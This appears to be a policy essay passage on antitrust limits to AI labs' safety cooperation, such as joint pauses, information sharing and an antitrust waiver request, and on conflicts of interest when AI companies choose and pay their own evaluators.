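Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. If the court applied the *per se* rule, the companies' concern for safety would be no defence.

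A safety justification might not help much under the rule of reason either. In 1978, the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price before a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this argument because the rule of reason concerns an agreement's effect on competition, and companies cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers would do better to argue that a shared safety standard helps the market work, for example because customers cannot judge the risks themselves.

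Other kinds of cooperation carry much less antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy statement in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Developers that warn each other about a new jailbreak are sharing this kind of technical information. The statement doesn't protect them if they share business plans, such as when they intend to release their next models.

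*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several forms of cooperation, including joint tests, reports of incidents and near misses, shared computing power for safety work, and an agreement to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. Some sharing already happens through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but few details are public.

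A federal law on cooperative research guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to joint projects, and it limits damages if the participants notify the government. Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for AI developers. Each company can still decide on its own to slow down, and companies may generally lobby together for a law that would slow all of them.

Anthropic (2023) asked regulators for guidance on safety cooperation years before the current debate. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Amodei asked in September 2026 for an antitrust waiver that would let developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes his request as narrow. But Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports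 that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption.

Officials were sceptical of the request for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, thought existing law could accommodate safety cooperation and offered to meet any developer with a concern. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes a different structure for safety talks.

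By mid-October, the Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance. Companies can already ask the department whether it would object to a planned project, a procedure known as a business review. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that policymakers already have the tools to permit such cooperation. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) is more doubtful about a coordinated, verified pause.

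Antitrust law is a weak reason for refusing to share test methods or incident reports, because officials have said publicly that it allows genuine safety work. It is a much better reason for not agreeing with a rival on when to stop training. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, suggests getting around this by using the Defense Production Act, which can protect government-approved agreements between companies, to set up an industry consortium. The consortium would fund outside evaluators and enforce coordinated slowdowns. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate, still open in mid-November, about whether safety cooperation needs special protection.

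### Evaluators chosen by the companies they check

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, and an evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not get invited back. Some evaluators also have other business with the companies. Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. Accenture is large enough not to need Anthropic's fees, but it could lose a valuable partner by criticising Anthropic too strongly.

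The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that outside evaluations have ended up helping the AI companies. An approving report can reassure customers and legislators even if the evaluator saw only part of the company's work, and it can make a binding law seem less urgent.

Evidence from another industry supports the worry that auditors will favor the companies that pay them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired and paid their own auditors. Those auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when actual levels were higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the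 factories went on to pollute less.

Defenders of embedded evaluators can point out that investors find financial audits useful even though companies choose and pay their auditors. But those audits are useful in large part because the law regulates auditors. After the Enron scandal, Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect their work.

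METR is more independent than Accenture. It is a nonprofit whose findings Anthropic cannot veto, and its reputation depends on other developers and governments trusting those findings. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. It has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding instead of charging a fee, though they would still need an invitation.

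The Gujarat experiment suggests that both problems could be remedied if developers paid into a common fund and a public body assigned the evaluators. Illinois law does not go that far, since it leaves developers to commission their own auditors.
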